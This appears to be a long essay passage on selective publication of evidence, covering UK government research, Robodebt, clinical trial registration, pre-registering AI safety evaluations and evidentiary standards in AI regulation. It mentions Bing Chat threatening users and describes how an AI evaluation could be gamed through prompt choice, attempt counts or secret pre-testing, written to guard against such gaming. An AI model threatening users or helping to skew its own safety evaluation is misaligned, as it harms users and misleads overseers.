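Sedley's main proposal was a public register of all research that government commissions from outside. Each entry would name the department and the researchers, describe what they were measuring and how, and give a timetable for completion, peer review and publication. Any later change to the entry would need an explanation. He also wanted research published before the policy that depends on it, or at the latest alongside it. If a department thought a study was bad, it should publish the study with a critique.

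Jonathan Portes, a former chief economist at the Cabinet Office, told the inquiry that ministers who can't control publication will commission less research. He wanted independent evaluation offices with protected budgets instead. Sedley answered that departments with registers were among the most active in research. This is somewhat reassuring, but those departments may have needed more research than others.

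Sedley's cases also suggest that a register may not be enough. The environment and health departments already had public databases of the research they commissioned, yet six of his nine cases involved one or the other. The environment department's system recorded when a project should start and finish, but had no field for the intended publication date. Without that date, a register can't show whether a study's publication is late.

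The government did not take up the proposal. When Baroness O'Neill asked about it in the House of Lords in June 2017, the minister answered that departments could already publish research on GOV.UK (Hansard, 2017). He added that the head of the Treasury had written to his counterparts to remind them of the existing rules. Baroness Hollis replied that delay was "effectively suppression" when research came out after the debate it should have informed.

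Parts of Sedley's idea have since appeared in other forms. Government Social Research's *Publication protocol*, updated in 2022, calls for the prompt release of all social research by or for government departments, and for advance publication of research protocols and analysis plans. It does not bind agencies and other public bodies outside the departments. In March 2025 the government launched an online registry of evaluations of its policies and programmes. The Evaluation Task Force's *The Evaluation Registry* (2025) says that departments should enter planned and current evaluations as well as finished ones, and reports more than 1,750 entries by June 2025. It credits the National Audit Office and a parliamentary committee with pressing for the registry, and does not mention Sedley. The registry covers only evaluations, and each organisation oversees its own entries, so an outsider may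 not notice a missing one.

### Checking the government's models

A department can publish an analysis on time and still get it wrong. In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast main line because it had miscalculated how much financial backing each bidder needed. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then head of the Treasury, reviewed the models that departments relied on, and his review led to a manual called the Aqua Book (for "analytical quality assurance"). The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), replaced a ten-year-old edition.

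*The Aqua Book* has one person commission an analysis, another carry it out and a third provide assurance that it is sound, according to Beeley's notes, which reproduce parts of the earlier edition. The commissioner must make sure the analysts understand the context of the question, so that they can see where a mistake would do the most damage. *Quality assuring analysis*, a guide for government data specialists, applies these checks to anything that turns an input into an output, from a machine learning model to a sum on the back of a napkin.

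The Aqua Book's guidance is meant to prevent honest mistakes, but it could also limit selective use. People tend to look harder for errors in results they dislike. If every model is checked in proportion to its importance, models with unwelcome results no longer get extra scrutiny. However, the checker usually works for the same government as whoever commissioned the model, and unpublished internal checks can't reassure outsiders.

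### Robodebt and the unfinished report

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded money from people it claimed had been overpaid welfare. It estimated their fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would give them an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, so they would appear to owe the government money.

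Some officials had doubts from the beginning. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director who objected in 2014 to the lack of testing. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

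Something similar happened to the consultants' review. In early 2017, while the national ombudsman was investigating the scheme, the head of the Department of Human Services hired the firm PwC to review it for almost $1 million. A PwC partner later testified that the review had found "a lot of flaws". The firm had written a detailed 70-page draft when the government told it that a full report was not required.

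A department that has only a draft can know about a problem without having formally received a finding. Its officials can then tell a minister or an ombudsman, perhaps truthfully, that they have no final advice against the scheme. Drafts also have innocent uses. Lawyers send them so that clients can correct the facts, and a manager may learn all she needs from a consultant's presentation.

Ministers can also benefit from not asking for their department's legal advice, because they can always say later that the department misadvised them. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt said that one minister, Christian Porter, should "at least" have told his department to show him any legal advice it had, according to the Goulburn Post. In 2026 another former minister said that he had followed his department's advice and that the advice was wrong, AAP reported.

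In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials finalise legal advice within three months of receiving it or give reasons for leaving it in draft, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle (the Commission's website lists 57). The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people over the scheme and made no further recommendations in its March 2026 report.

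The three-month rule would have forced somebody to decide what to do with the 2018 advice. It would not have applied to PwC's review, which was not legal advice. It also does not help when officials avoid asking a lawyer. Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance, because governments usually keep both draft and final legal advice confidential.

### What the rules would ask of a government AI evaluation

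A government institute that tests AI models could not easily copy the 12-month calendar, because companies decide when their models come out. It could instead promise to publish its results by a fixed deadline, perhaps 30 days after testing ends or the day the model is released, whichever is later. The head of testing would approve the text and the date, and ministers would comment separately. If ministers or the developer saw the results early, the institute would publish a list of who saw them and when. Details that would help someone build a weapon should stay secret, but the institute can usually publish how many tests a model passed and failed.

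Britain's 2025 standards on public use cover research by public bodies, so they already seem to apply to government tests of AI models. A minister who cites an unpublished test should expect the department to publish it, ideally the same day. A summary saying only that the model passed would not let readers check the claim.

The institute would also make a register entry before testing began, naming the model and whoever asked for the evaluation, listing the planned tests and giving a publication date. In the earlier example of twenty tests, the entry would let readers see that nineteen other tests were planned besides the one reported as a pass. British law has required researchers to register clinical trials since 28 April 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's announcement of new transparency data. But the Evaluation Registry was built for government programmes, not AI models.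 Following the Aqua Book, someone other than the testers would check the methods, especially whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

Finally, the institute would have to finish the evaluations it starts. A limit shorter than three months would make sense because AI changes quickly. If the institute or a minister stopped an evaluation early, the register would show who stopped it and why, along with any results so far. Portes's warning applies here too, because officials who must publish every result may decide to test fewer models. A rule setting out in advance which models the institute must test would make it harder for them to do so.

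## Registering medical trials before the results are known

In 2000, the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials much like the one Sedley proposed. Researchers have since measured how selectively companies and journals published trials, and how much that has improved.

### How a register works

Pre-registration means publicly recording a study's tests, measures and analysis before anyone knows the results. Researchers planning a medical trial enter its purpose, design and the kinds of patient who can join in a public register. They also name a primary outcome, the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, such as deaths from heart disease. The register dates the entry and keeps the old version if the researchers change it. When the trial ends, they must report the results, good or bad, and anyone can compare the entry with the journal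 article.

Naming the primary outcome in advance matters because trials measure many things, and researchers who choose it after seeing the results can pick the most favorable result, like the developer with twenty safety tests. By the usual statistical standard, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on one outcome named beforehand, but about a 40% chance of appearing to help on at least one of twenty independent outcomes.

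The duty to report deals with trials whose results are never reported at all. Readers of a register know that a trial took place and can be suspicious when its results don't appear.

### Antidepressants in print and in the regulator's files

To measure selective publication, researchers need a complete list of trials, including the ones that never reached a journal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs, because companies seeking approval must send it their trial plans beforehand and all the results afterwards. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used these files to trace 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then looked for the matching articles:

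| What happened to the trial | FDA judged it positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published in line with the FDA's view | 37 | 3 |
| Published as if positive | – | 11 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |

Of the 51 published articles, 48 (94%) reported success, but according to the FDA, only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) had succeeded. The drugs did work better than a placebo, but the articles exaggerated their advantage by 32% overall, and by as much as 69% for one drug. Turner's team could not tell whether companies had held articles back or journals had rejected them.

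In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law required registration for many trials and called for a public database of results.

In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately published all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The published trials overstated the drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

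Six of the other eight negative trials were never published. The remaining two were published only in a joint article, which used a different method from the trials' main analysis to account for patients who dropped out, and so found a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the original method, the benefit was no longer significant.

In Turner and colleagues' list of trials, negative trials were published more often if they were listed with a registry number. All eight with a number were published, six of them accurately, compared with only one of the seven without a number. But five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, so that drug's history could account for most of the difference. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but add that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have produced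 much of it anyway.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen (57%) of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

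Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate. This is the study's best evidence that registration made a difference.

Still, a before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because there were no unregistered trials after 2000 to compare with and other things changed around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the Institute had become directly involved in most of the trials it funded.

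Another doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the register did not yet exist, so their researchers must have registered them after work had begun. Registering late could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced the original designs. A stronger study would compare registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments from the same years.

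### Switched outcomes and registered reports

A register entry prevents outcome switching only if somebody compares it with the article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They looked in each article for the outcomes that the researchers had specified in a protocol or register before the trial began. If the article declared a change, they counted it as correct reporting.

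The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that these were new. The team wrote correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

The figure of 58 out of 67 overstates the problem, because trials had about twelve secondary outcomes each and one missing outcome was enough to prompt a letter. The *New England Journal* reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes correctly. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better, but they cite a review of eight studies on this question, in which switching favoured significant results in half the trials. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, far less time than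 running one.

Registered reports address the incentive to switch. Reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal provisionally accepts the study before its results exist. Editors then can't favor exciting results, and researchers don't need a positive finding to get published. Turner and colleagues counted more than 300 journals that offered this option in 2021, but few major medical journals were among them. Vaccaro (2026) writes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Part of that difference may arise because careful researchers are more likely to register.

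### How many trials report their results

US law generally gives the people responsible for a trial one year after it ends to submit the results. In spring 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of keeping unfavourable results secret. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) mostly blames missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. People disagreed in the same way about Sedley's missing research. The FDA's figure can't settle whether companies are hiding unfavourable results, because nobody knows what the missing results would show.

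Enforcement has been weak. Wicks and Clissold count 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists no fine for any of the eight. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies in October 2026.

A European Union law that took effect in 2022 requires trials to report results within twelve months. Bruckner reports in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* that, of the first 234 trials that became due, 116 reported on time, 20 reported late, and 98 published no substantive results. His team also found 47 documents filed as results that omitted the number of participants, the data for some primary outcomes, or both. The register had accepted them because nobody checked what the files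 contained. These are early figures from a register of more than 8,400 trials, most of them unfinished or only recently completed. The European Medicines Agency plans a campaign to encourage timely reporting.

These laws have worked poorly even though they carry penalties. But a register at least lets outsiders count the missing results, which Sedley could not do for government research.

### Pre-registration in AI research

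AI researchers need pre-registration even more than doctors do, because they can repeat an experiment with different wording in seconds and for pennies. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to be drawn towards a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, language models appeared to show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, so a researcher could have published whichever result she liked without inventing data.

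Vaccaro proposes a template that records the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for retries and refusals, and how many prompts the researchers tried beforehand. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI conferences and journals require pre-registration, which they did not do at the time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether a test's developers publicly recorded its design before building it.

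The proposal closest to AI safety is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. It asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Such a statement makes it harder to change the threshold after a model has crossed it.

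Uses of preregistration in AI research are modest so far. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, fixed its test data, scoring and stopping rules in advance. It also limited the number of changes that could be made to the system and recorded every failed attempt. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, registered its plan and listed its departures from it. However, the time stamp it cites shows only that registration came before the article went online, not before the researchers saw their data. Neither is a case of an AI company testing its most advanced model for dangerous abilities.

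### A sample entry for an AI evaluation

Suppose a developer is training a model called Larch 3 and wants to know whether it could carry out cyberattacks. With all names and numbers invented, its register entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Registered | 1 March 2027, before training ends |
| Question | Can the model take over a small company's computer network without human help? |
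| Model version | The first version that the developer considers for release. The developer adds a digital fingerprint of the model file before the first attempt |
| Tasks | 40 simulated networks, set B, version 1.2, which an outside tester holds |
| Number of attempts | 10 on each network, 400 in total |
| Help given to the model | Standard hacking tools, safeguards off, no internet, no human hints, up to 5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. A sealed annex contains the prompts |
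| Earlier work | The team tried 15 prompts on Larch 2 and kept the most successful one |
| Main outcome | The number of networks that the model takes over at least once |
| Threshold | At 8 or more, the developer will not release the model without the extra safeguards in the annex |
| Analysis | A count of networks, plus the success rate over all 400 attempts. If the model refuses more than 20 attempts, a low count is not a pass |
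| Faulty runs | If the software crashes, the tester repeats the attempt once and reports it |
| Release date | Full results on the day the model comes out, or by 1 September 2027 if it doesn't |

The number of attempts could decide the result. If Larch 3 had a 5% chance of success each time it attacked a network, one attempt per network would let it take over about two of the 40, well below the threshold. With ten attempts per network, it would take over about 16, twice the threshold. If the developer could choose the number of attempts afterwards, it could truthfully report either result.

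The help given to the model matters just as much. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% with better software. Trying many prompts beforehand is good practice, as long as the team keeps the one that makes the model most capable. A team that kept the weakest prompt would get a reassuring result, and the "earlier work" field makes that choice visible.

A registered test can still be a bad one. The developer could set the threshold at 30 networks, just as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could design a favourable investigation and report it in full. But critics could object to the threshold in March, before anyone knew whether the model had passed.

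### Models that change every week

AI models change quickly, so a model may be out of date by the time its developer has registered a test. The sample entry avoids this problem by giving a rule for choosing which version to test. A developer that retrains the model after the test would have to repeat the test or state plainly that the results belong to an earlier version.

Frequent model releases can even help preregistration. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers register an experiment and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that they can't try it on that model beforehand. Among the models studied, which came from four companies, the median wait for the next release was 10.3 days.

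Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in scientific reviews from 2020, which were presumably written by people. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, when the second day was no more likely than the first to be lower in calories. The team used eleven combinations of prompts and settings, and noted which ones produced a false finding on one model. The false finding did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the part of the study that the team had registered, it did not recur in six of seven cases.

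The diary experiment provides little evidence about deliberate manipulation, because chance could produce a similar result. The team counted a false finding whenever a model chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs. Coin tosses would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to recur about 69% of the time, close to the 73% that the team observed. The experiment does show that a fresh test removes many false findings, including lucky ones, which a safety regulator would also want.

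### Leaked tests and sealed entries

Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. A register can avoid this by publishing the number of tasks and attempts, the threshold and the dates, while keeping the questions sealed.

A developer can seal a file with a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short string of characters. The developer publishes the string and keeps the file. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a different string, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string if the file is too long or random to guess. When the developer later shows the file to an auditor or the public, they can confirm that it matches the string.

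A developer could abuse sealing by filing ten sealed entries, each with a different threshold, and opening only the one that its model passed. To prevent this, the register would have to show how many entries each developer has sealed, and developers would have to open all of them by a fixed date, at least to an auditor.

The developer could also run the tests secretly before registering them. This is a much bigger risk than in medicine, where it is hard to hide a trial with hundreds of patients. A time stamp shows when an entry reached the register but not what its author already knew. The best protection is probably an outside tester who keeps the questions from the developer, which also stops the developer from training its model on them. Where this isn't possible, the developer can at least register the tests before training ends, when it can't yet have run them on the finished model.

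### Room for exploration

Vaccaro's template allows exploratory work as long as researchers label it as such. This addresses some testers' worry that registration would stop them from following up surprises. A rule that allowed only planned tests would make AI less safe, because many dangerous behaviours are ones that nobody thought to test for.

Labeling a test as unplanned should matter more when the result is reassuring than when it is alarming, because a model that fails at a task in testing may still be able to do it, while one success proves that it can. A developer should act immediately if an unplanned test shows that its model can break into a network, but it shouldn't present unplanned tests that found nothing as its main evidence of safety. An alarming transcript doesn't show how often a model misbehaves, so testers would need to register a new test and count every attempt to find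 out.

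## Unequal standards of proof in the debate over AI regulation

An official who dislikes the result of a registered safety test can accept that it is genuine and still say that it isn't enough to act on. Sometimes the official is right, because weak evidence shouldn't settle high-stakes decisions. The standard of proof becomes unequal when the same official would have accepted equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation accuse each other of this.

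### How politicians read unwelcome figures

For *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take part in experiments, and 954 did. In one experiment, councillors saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, but councillors had to work out the percentages themselves. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors chose the better one, whatever their politics.

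Other councillors saw the same figures labelled "public school" and "private school". Danish parties have long disagreed about how far private firms should provide public services. Across this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84–98% of the councillors whose views best matched the figures read them correctly, compared with only 38–61% of those whose views clashed most with them. The effect was statistically clear in three of the four comparisons. In the school experiment, 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a similar pattern, so politicians were not unusually bad at reading the figures.

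Supplying more evidence didn't help. In a third experiment, councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures about patients' recovery at public and private rehabilitation centres. Every row favoured the same provider by about the same margin. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors whose views the figures suited most and least grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. This was mostly because councillors who liked the answer got it right more often, while the others hardly changed. The gap also grew when the public provider was better, but that could have been chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that extra figures failed to persuade the doubters, but only weak evidence that they backfired.

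Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tried an obvious remedy, which was to make people justify their answers. They told some participants in advance that they would have to write an argument suitable for somebody who disagreed. The figures this time concerned care for the elderly, and 889 councillors and 2,109 members of the public took part:

| Group | Correct when the figures suited their views most | Correct when the figures suited them least | Gap |
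| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Councillors, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to justify an answer made the public less biased but made councillors more biased. The improvement among the public is uncertain (p = 0.09) and is no longer marginally significant if the analysis includes people who failed an attention check. The result for councillors is more certain, but it seems to come from the same 2014 survey as Baekgaard and colleagues' experiments, so the two studies are probably not independent.

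In a separate experiment, councillors who had to justify themselves spent 21% longer looking at the information, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The extra bias came from politicians with at least five years in office, and those elected the year before showed none. In their written arguments, experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them and raise other matters, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. This part of Christensen and Moynihan's analysis was exploratory, but it shows how somebody can change the standard of proof without disputing the numbers.

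Politicians sometimes follow research. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 38% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited mayors' municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by about 10 percentage points.

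In a second experiment, 764 Brazilian officials estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores and then learned what a real study had found. On average they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result, though about 28% didn't change theirs at all. They gave no extra weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

The difference between the two countries probably has more to do with the subject than with the politicians. Reminder letters are cheap and not obviously controversial, and mayors want the revenue, whereas the Danish experiments used an issue that divides the parties. In AI policy, officials may be open to evidence on technical details, such as which security tests work, long after they have decided whether to regulate. Evidence is likely to help most if it reaches them before they have taken a public position.

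### The argument against waiting for evidence

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Others called more generally for "evidence-based AI policy". Seventeen researchers wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers made major commitments.

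Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence before regulating favours whoever controls the evidence. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid investigating risks closely, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a possible danger could be used against them in court.

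Even honest researchers find some harms easier to study than others. For example, training a model to stop making openly prejudiced statements is much easier than measuring subtler bias. A good safety record is also poor evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues quote past debates to show that calls for more evidence have a history. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take "no action" on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Both sound much like the objections to SB 1047.

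The resemblance is weaker evidence of evasion than it seems, because all these precedents come from cases in which the danger turned out to be real. People who correctly doubted false alarms must have said similar things. The doctor in 1965 was also asking for evidence that already existed, since the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI models would cause mass casualties, so a similar request could be reasonable.

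Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Their paper lists 15 process measures, including registering advanced models with the government, publishing risk assessments by outsiders, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI risks.

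Companies may fear that this information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only if the evidence persuades people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Their answer on cost is weaker because they point only to the leading developers' earlier voluntary promises to do much of this work, which are little evidence of the burden on smaller firms.

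### The case for caution about regulating

In his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but his main objection was to how the bill determined which models to regulate. It covered models based on their cost and computing power, although he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

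These objections could support a broader law as easily as no law. Casper and colleagues concede that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, but think they may be the only usable ones until governments can test models well. If the rule only requires registration, a badly drawn threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork. SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and that provision needed stronger evidence by the paper's own distinction.

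In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at nearly all mental tasks. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but there are no earlier general intelligences to count. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such speculative numbers.

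The lack of past data is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a precise figure for the probability, and equally anyone who says it is too small to matter. If nobody can estimate the risk, the cases for a costly ban and for assuming that all is well are both weak. The case is strongest for cheap measures that would be useful across a wide range of risks.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The comparison is sensible, since a model that repeats what any search engine would find adds little danger. But somebody has to measure the marginal risk, and developers are usually best placed to do it.

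### California's expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise him on regulating AI. He had just taken a public position on the subject when he commissioned this inquiry and chose its leaders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out as a draft in March, was opened for comments, and was released in final form in June.

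The report rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, though it doesn't argue for or against any bill. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do great damage. In other fields, companies' own predictions have been good. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63–83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report concludes that governments should use industry's expertise but have independent people check its claims.

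It also found that the evidence had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their subject. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Both companies have since released much more capable models. Anyone who had opposed SB 1047 only for lack of evidence had reason to reconsider by the summer of 2025.

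The report by Bommasani and colleagues recommended disclosure rules, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. These recommendations are close to the proposals of Casper and colleagues, even though five of the report's contributors, including Li and Bommasani, were among the seventeen researchers whose article had asked for a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues had criticised that article as vague and complained that five of its authors, including Li, did not disclose their ties to companies. The two groups seem to have disagreed more about what "evidence-based" implied than about what to do next. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mostly on disclosure and incident reports.

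The report does not specify how much evidence would justify stronger measures. It quotes an international scientific report on the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may prove unnecessary but waiting "could leave society unprepared". Someone can accept that description and still ask for more evidence indefinitely.

### Do safety advocates select evidence too?

Advocates of regulation can use evidence as selectively as companies can, by treating every failed test as proof of danger and every passed test as meaningless. Bad results do count for more than good ones as evidence of what a model can do, but not as evidence of how often it misbehaves. An advocate who demands proof that a model is safe is also asking for something current tests can't provide.

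*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments that companies, campaign groups, universities and others had sent to US federal agencies in 40 consultations related to AI. In comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Only individuals cited less than businesses did.

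Tran and colleagues think that some businesses' sparse use of sources conflicts with companies' demands for evidence-based policy. It looks like a double standard, but they didn't check whether the businesses that cited little were the ones making the demands. A company may also know things from its own work that no published source contains. Counting sources doesn't show whether they are good, or whether the commenter left out others that disagreed. For the same reason, the study's description of civil society groups as "honest brokers" is too generous. A group can cite many kinds of sources and still choose each one because it supports the group's position.

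The figures on self-citation are less favourable to campaigners. Thirty-eight organisations produced 55% of all commenters' citations to their own organisation's work. Thirteen of these were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Citing one's own research isn't wrong, but it gives a regulator a narrower range of evidence than the number of references suggests.

Selecting evidence by political side is also common outside AI. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis by Furnas, LaPira and Wang of the science that US congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5% of the papers were cited on both sides of the party divide. On these findings, it is fair to accuse advocates of selecting evidence, but nobody has shown that they do so more than companies. Companies also have an advantage over campaigners because they control most of the unpublished test results.

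### Would "gold standard science" help?

In May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". Under the order, as Tran and colleagues summarise it, federal agencies must base decisions on reproducible, transparent science, and scientists should be open about uncertainty, accept negative results and avoid conflicts of interest. An agency that applied these standards to every study would find it harder to rely on a company's unpublished tests or a campaigner's anecdotes.

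The danger is that officials could apply the order's requirements unevenly. Few studies meet every requirement, so an official who wants to dismiss one can nearly always find a fault. The order makes senior appointees in each agency responsible for handling alleged violations, and an administration can choose these people for their loyalty. It also discourages agencies from relying on very unlikely, overly precautionary scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise relevant. That could stop an agency from presenting a worst case as a forecast, as the British government did with Iraq's weapons, but it could also exclude the rare disasters that worry people most about AI.

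AI research would have particular trouble meeting a requirement that studies be reproducible. A developer may withdraw the model that outsiders tested, and nobody can then repeat the test. Some results about biological weapons should stay secret. If an agency set aside every study that failed the requirement, the usual result would be no new rule, so a requirement that looks neutral would favour opponents of regulation.

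The order could therefore guard against selective use of evidence or enable it, depending on who applies it and to what. Outsiders would find it hard to tell honest quality control from appointees' subjective judgements unless each agency published a list of every study it had checked, who had asked for the check, and the result. An agency that tests whether claims about AI's dangers are reproducible should apply the same test to claims about AI's economic benefits.

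### Stating the threshold first

Setting a decision rule in advance means stating publicly, before the results are known, which result will lead to which action. The simplest rule compares the cost of a precaution, C, with the harm it would prevent. If the harm has size L and probability p, the expected loss is p × L without the precaution and C with it, assuming that the precaution works completely. The precaution is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

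Suppose a government could delay a new AI model for a month while outside testers fix a weakness that criminals might use to attack hospitals' computers. The delay would cost $20 million and an attack would do $4 billion of damage, so the break-even chance of an attack is 0.5% ($20 million divided by $4 billion). In January the minister publishes these figures and promises to order the delay if independent assessors put the chance above that.

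In March the assessors report a 2% chance of an attack. The expected loss is $80 million, four times the cost of the delay. The minister now says the evidence is too weak because an attack is still very unlikely, and that she would act if one were more likely than not. This raises her threshold from 0.5% to 50%. A 50% threshold would be right only if the delay cost $2 billion instead of $20 million, or if the attack did only $40 million of damage. Journalists can ask her which of the two figures has changed. If she had published nothing in January, her request for stronger evidence would have seemed prudent.

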